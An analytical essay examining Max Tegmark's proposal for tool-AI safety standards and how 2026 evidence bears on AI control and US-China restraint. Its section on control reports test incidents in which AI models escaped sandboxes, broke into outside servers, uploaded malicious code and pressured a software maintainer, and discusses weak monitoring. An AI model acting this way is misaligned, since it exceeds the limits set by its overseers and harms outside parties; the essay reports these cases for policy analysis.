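A controllable tool might also help someone build an AI that nobody can control. The commenter Tamsin said that a harmless superhuman assistant would be "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants of that kind and allow more limited ones. But ordinary programming assistants already speed up AI research, so developing tools at full speed brings AGI closer even if every tool is safe. By July 2026 Tegmark had a partial answer. In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, an interview on the American news programme Democracy Now!, he called for a red line that "nobody is allowed to do recursive self-improvement". He described the full version as pressing a button and coming back later to find that one model has built the next. It would be much harder to tell whether a company had crossed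 the line if people there still made the decisions and AI did most of the work than in that extreme case.

### Whether tools can compete

Bogdan, another commenter who answered Tegmark's challenge, doubted that tool AI could compete, perhaps even in 2024. He asked what would happen to o1-preview, then OpenAI's new reasoning model. He argued that nobody knew how to confidently guarantee its safety, and that this would get harder with its successors because developers could no longer argue that the models were too weak to do much harm. The West would therefore have to either abandon that line of research or stretch the word "tool" to cover it. Tegmark replied to another part of Bogdan's comment but not to this one.

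Tegmark gave a kind of answer in his essay, where he wrote that AGI would not add much value "at the present time" beyond what tool AI could deliver, and that it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for safe AGI. Mathematics in 2026 is a good test of the first claim. In the Democracy Now! broadcast, Hinton said a chatbot had found an original proof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Tegmark said there that AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and was proving new theorems. Unlike AlphaFold, a chatbot runs on a general-purpose model.

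If such models are tools, they support Tegmark's case, because they have produced original mathematics without AGI. He said in July that AGI did not exist yet. On a measure he helped devise, GPT-4 was 27% of the way there and GPT-5 was 57%. But a model can fall short of AGI and still not be a tool. Under the rule Tegmark gave Gordon, a model needs a quantitative guarantee, and no developer has published one for these models. On that reading, his strategy would have kept them off the market, and waiting would have meant going without their proofs.

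A regulator could avoid some of this by approving uses instead of models. A model that has no internet access, writes only proofs, and sends them to a separate program that checks each step might be safe enough even if nobody trusts the model. Tegmark would probably approve. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni describes a debate in which he and Tegmark agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need (Etzioni 2026, *Etzioni on AI*). Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, because a proof is useful even if the model that wrote it is isolated, whereas an agent that runs a business or defends a network is useful largely because of its access. The competitiveness objection is therefore weak for science that people can check and strong for agents, which are what companies and armies most want.

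### Enforcement

One commenter warned that the US or China could set standards for consumer products while pursuing AGI for its armed forces. A drug regulator finds out about a new drug because a company wants to sell it, but a secret military AGI would never go on sale. Tegmark's rule for development would forbid such a project, though the government would be enforcing the rule against itself. He relies on the government's wish to remain in power, and as the worked example showed, that is enough only if its leaders think loss of control is nearly certain.

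Another commenter thought that both countries would pause if each could verify that the other had paused, but that this would be much harder to verify than with nuclear weapons. He suggested that a country that shared its monitoring reports on a particular risk should see other countries' reports on that risk in return. This might build some trust about known data centres, but it would not reveal hidden ones.

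The falling cost of AGI may be a bigger problem. A commenter called Nathan expected algorithms to keep improving even if every large training run stopped at once. He thought that within ten years a self-improving AGI would come within reach of small private data centres, then home servers, and finally ordinary computers. To prevent that, governments would have to confiscate powerful personal computers, block encrypted traffic and inspect one another's secret military sites. He did not believe they would, however frightened they were.

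How much this matters depends on how fast the cost falls. Suppose, for illustration, that training an AGI costs $1 billion and that the cost halves every year. After ten years it would cost about $1 million, and after 20 years about $1,000. Almost anyone could then afford to train one by the end of the couple of decades that Tegmark is willing to wait. His strategy requires more than patience, because researchers must solve the control problem before enforcement breaks down.

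Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the objection about China was "very much a red herring", repeating his argument that Beijing would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. He added that China had recently cracked down on AI companions and requires labels on AI-generated content. Those rules show that Beijing is willing to restrain its companies, but not that it fears losing control of AI, since a government could ban AI companions and still want AGI. In September 2026 Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering" (Wilkins, 2026, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"*). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That is close to what Tegmark would prohibit. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese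 AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they want AGI and do not yet see the danger that is supposed to deter them.

### Other ways to deal with a rival that keeps going

Three other proposals start from a similar worry about an uncontrolled race. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in *Time* in November 2024, countries would agree now to halt dangerous training if AI safety institutes later judged that loss of control was close. Leaders who doubt the danger could sign it, because it would require little of them unless the danger became real. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined, so members would still have to pressure a rival that stayed out.

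*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state which saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and perhaps with strikes on data centres. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. This form of deterrence doesn't require rivals to trust each other, but the saboteur has to find the project in time, and the target might treat the attack as an act of war.

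RAND, which Tegmark had named as a source of the entente idea, published a different approach in April 2026. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that nobody gains much by attacking first. The United States would not try to win the race or slow it down, and would prepare to live with the result if a rival kept going.

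Enduring a rival's progress makes sense if the rival stays in control of its AI. If Tegmark is right that the rival would lose control, better defences against its army are of limited use, and someone has to stop the project. Sabotage is the only one of these methods that might work against a determined government, but it could start the war that the RAND paper's proposals are meant to prevent. Tegmark proposes that the United States and China jointly press weaker countries, but he offers no method for either to use against the other.

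### How Tegmark's position developed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The statement was looser than Tegmark's 2024 plan because it applied to superintelligence but not AGI, and asked for agreement among scientists instead of a numerical safety standard.

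Tegmark defended the loose wording in a post later that autumn, saying experts could work out legal definitions once there was the political will for a ban. He also divided the AI safety community into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want to race. He said the first group tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies and the second binding standards. He had invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign the statement, and none did. Someone at one of those companies told Tegmark he would have signed if he had not feared for his career.

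Tegmark's division into two camps is too simple. In a poll of 39 users of a forum for effective altruists, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause now, 21% wanted a pause if some threshold was reached, and 31% preferred other regulation. Only 5% wanted to speed up in a safe US laboratory, although one reader of the post had accused effective altruists of mostly wanting to race. A conditional pause does not fit well in either camp, and Amodei has since moved towards binding law while still wanting to keep the lead over China.

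During 2026 Tegmark argued for standards to a wider public. He told Democracy Now! that a New York sandwich shop with rats in its kitchen could not sell a sandwich, but its owner could legally release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds or a superintelligent robot that nobody could control. He talked less about national security than he had in 2024 and more about children, jobs and who will be in charge. In September, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that Tegmark wanted an "FDA for AI" and thought Washington was at last paying attention. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Hinton proposed a similar approval system the next month.

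The institute has meanwhile run the campaigns Pro-Human AI Declaration and Protect What's Human, and it grades AI companies on safety. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination that world leaders made at the United Nations in September, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

Tegmark and Etzioni agreed in their October debate that self-regulation by companies will not work. They disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error explained how OpenAI agents had broken out of a test that summer. The answer affects how much regulation is needed. Better engineering and tighter limits on access might be enough if people made a mistake, but a stronger model might find a way around those limits if the agents were pursuing goals of their own, as Tegmark believes. He returned to the subject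 on 13 November in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*.

In another October interview, reported by InternetUA, he said that people should think of superintelligent AI as a new species and not just a tool, because it could maintain and copy itself. People keep horses because they are useful or pleasant to have around, he said, but destroy ants that get in their way. Robots that wanted to cover California with data centres might see its residents as ants. This is somewhat at odds with his comparison to the FDA. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug after approving it, because drugs cannot copy themselves or resist a recall. With superintelligence, checks before release would come too late, and safety would depend almost entirely on the rules for development, the part of his plan that governments would find hardest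 to enforce.

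## Evidence since 2024 on control and on restraint

Tegmark's proposed rules on AI development would be necessary only if developers cannot control what they build. The rules would work only if the United States and China each had reasons to follow them. When Tegmark published his essay in 2024, both sides of the debate were mostly guessing about these two conditions, but evidence on each has appeared in 2026.

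### Can developers control their most capable models?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. A commentary by Zhong Yan on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, retells the company's account. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to find the limit of their abilities, but had cut them off from the internet. The models used a security flaw to get online. They worked out that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who searches the teacher's office for the answers. OpenAI said it had never before confirmed a model escaping a controlled test and attacking an outside system on its own.

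Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

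Tegmark and Etzioni disagreed about whether rogue AI or human error explained the OpenAI case. Human error clearly played a part at Anthropic, where correct settings would have kept the models offline. At OpenAI, the models got through a barrier the researchers had put up, which is harder to blame on carelessness alone. OpenAI's explanation was that the agents had been too fixed on a single goal. That differs from the hidden malice of Tegmark's committed Nazi, but his argument doesn't depend on malice, because a system that will break into a company to pass a test is already outside the limits people set for it.

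The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, learned more from its incident because it ran the scenario again. In a July test, Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although the same model, asked separately, often said that attacking would be harmful.

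The model could give the right answer about the ethics of an attack and still carry it out. Tegmark warned of this gap between words and goals in 2024. Newer Claude models attacked less, which gives some support to the view that developers will fix such faults as they find them. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would hold outside a test.

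The most reassuring verdict came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In a review published in October, METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind the judgement would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

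OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in a September essay, which incidents a month earlier had made topical. He wrote that no laboratory had solved the monitoring and alignment of such systems, according to *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). One difficulty is that a model's reasoning is now mixed up with outside tools, conversations with different people and the work of thousands of other agents, so developers struggle to keep a private draft of its thinking that nothing else has influenced. There may soon be too many connections for people to monitor hybrid systems, as one of Tegmark's commenters had hoped they could.

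The incidents and METR's review cannot settle whether people can control AGI, because the models tested fell short of AGI, their testers had asked them to attack things, and some of the usual safeguards were off. An optimist can reasonably say that companies found the faults before they could do much harm. METR's verdict adds little support for that optimism, however, because it relies on the models' limited capability, the one safeguard that a race to AGI is certain to remove. The evidence strongly supports Tegmark's claim that nobody yet has a reliable method of control. It only moderately supports his prediction that nobody will have one in time, because that also depends on how fast control research improves.

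### Does China race whatever America does?

The United States has not held back on AGI, so the available evidence shows only how China behaves while America races. In 2024 Tegmark remarked that China's leaders seemed more worried about AI than Western leaders did. To see whether that is still true, it helps to look at official policy, articles in Party journals and company statements separately.

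In public, Xi Jinping has consistently called for AI that is safe and controllable. He did so at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he also called for stronger awareness of risk, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, was still repeating the phrase on 1 December. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, argued in September that AI threatens Party rule and called for more control over it. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's AI race as inseparable from the Party's need to preserve its control.

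This fits Tegmark's view of Beijing's interests, but a government can fear what its citizens or foreign enemies might do with AI without fearing the AI itself. "Controllable" can also mean different things in Chinese policy. Yang Jianlei, writing in the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscript* in June, uses it to describe computing infrastructure that does not depend on foreign suppliers. He also quotes the current five-year plan's call to spread AI through the economy. Official policy is therefore to develop AI quickly and keep it under control, with no guidance on what to do if those aims conflict.

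The Party's journals have discussed that conflict more openly. In mid-November *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article may matter less than this suggests, because some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. It also did not call for slowing down.

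Other Party writing is mixed. In a July commentary, Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk but calls for faster governance, and certainly not for refusing to develop AI. Zhong blames the OpenAI incident partly on America's preference for markets over safety. In an article a month earlier, Yang had dismissed the idea that AI is a kind of "digital life", called AI a tool of production, and argued that foreign pressure often stimulates innovation. Outside the Party press, Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July that there had always been a risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction, according to Guancha. Such warnings are now respectable in China, but officials have not turned them into instructions.

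The armed forces are getting a different message. On 25 November, six days after Xi and Trump discussed keeping AI under human control, Zhang Xicheng wrote in the Chinese military's newspaper that there was no alternative to striving for the lead in military AI. He compared the competition to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first, because a country that is slow may never catch up. He was writing about drones, sensors and command systems, which Tegmark would count as tools, so the article does not contradict Tegmark's plan. But it shows how hard it would be to persuade the same officers that AGI is an exception.

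Chinese companies talk about self-improvement much as American ones do. Besides Zhipu's plan for a model that trains itself, jacquesthibs reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese models are also getting close to the American ones. Zhou Li notes in a September essay that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, fourth of 189 models. Beijing has let its companies pursue self-improvement openly, which is better evidence of its present policy than any journal article.

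How they got so close matters to the dispute. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made a similar accusation in a memo that Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) described in May. In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

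American officials present this as a reason to be tougher on China, but it also weakens the case for racing. A company that learns from someone else's models has less to learn when those models stop improving. Hyams, who sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI guardrails, concludes that Chinese companies advance mainly at the American pace and would probably slow if the Americans did. He also gives an estimate that they own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. In November Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

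If the official is right, China could catch up with an America that had paused, but overtaking it would be much harder. In the payoff example, a rival racing alone was assumed to reach AGI, and on this evidence that is uncertain, at least for some years. If the other two are right, an American pause would slow China less. Yang admits that China has been better at improving on other people's ideas than at coming up with its own, though he expects this to change.

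Beijing might also misread an American slowdown. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in the September talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. If the Chinese government believes this, it might take an offer of restraint as a sign that it is winning.

Tegmark's remark about Chinese leaders holds up fairly well when they are compared with the White House. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more measured tone. The evidence on conduct moderately favours Tegmark's critics, since China is plainly racing now, but it doesn't show that China would race whatever America did. The distillation evidence suggests that the American pace affects how fast China can go, but nobody has tested whether it also affects the pace China wants.

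### Do states restrain AI out of self-interest?

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. In these statements the phrase covers AI in general, not only the superintelligence Tegmark wants to prevent.

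CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, a real danger after the events of the summer, but it would not stop anyone from building the agents. Kratsios said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

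Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen, where Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. The next day, in Washington, he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the only details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that both sides wanted a human involved before any major military operation.

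The Chinese account is less detailed. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reproduces a report by the state news agency Xinhua. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The report mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also notes that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work. So far, only one of the two governments has announced the joint guardrails.

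Even so, the military understanding is a small point in Tegmark's favour, since two rivals appear to agree on a limit that each would want anyway. But it limits how armies use AI, not what companies build, and it doesn't require either country to give up a weapon or let the other inspect anything.

Washington has meanwhile continued to compete. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again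 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The clearest case of a government restraining a leading American model happened before any of these talks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. This shows that a government committed to winning the race will still act against its own country's best models when it sees a security threat. But the threat it saw was a foreign rival, not the model. Tegmark's argument depends on governments reacting the same way to the danger that nobody controls the AI, and the summer's incidents did not produce a comparable response.

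In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the technology. In November the libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Tegmark's commenters had much the same difficulty with defining a tool. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, which is close to the red line Tegmark proposed in July. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so a bill has a better chance than before, but it would still need Trump's signature.

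Britain is seeking an international agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction, and said that humans must always keep control of it. His warning was more specific than anything Xi said in Shenzhen. Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, and plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States is an obvious opponent, since it has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which a parliamentary committee requested in September, whereas Tegmark recommends that national law come first.

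The record so far fairly strongly supports Tegmark's critics on this question. Governments have restricted chips, particular uses of AI and, in at least one case, access to particular models. Neither Washington nor Beijing has stopped its own companies from trying to build AGI, and the measures that would do so, like the audits and waiting periods Amodei proposed in November, have not been adopted.

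The binding law most like Tegmark's proposal is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. As Zhou describes it, the act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which resemble Tegmark's tiers, and takes effect in stages. It requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not require the quantitative safety guarantee at the centre of Tegmark's plan. The EU passed the act without waiting for a deal with America or China, but it had less to lose by acting first, since the companies closest to AGI are mostly American and Chinese.
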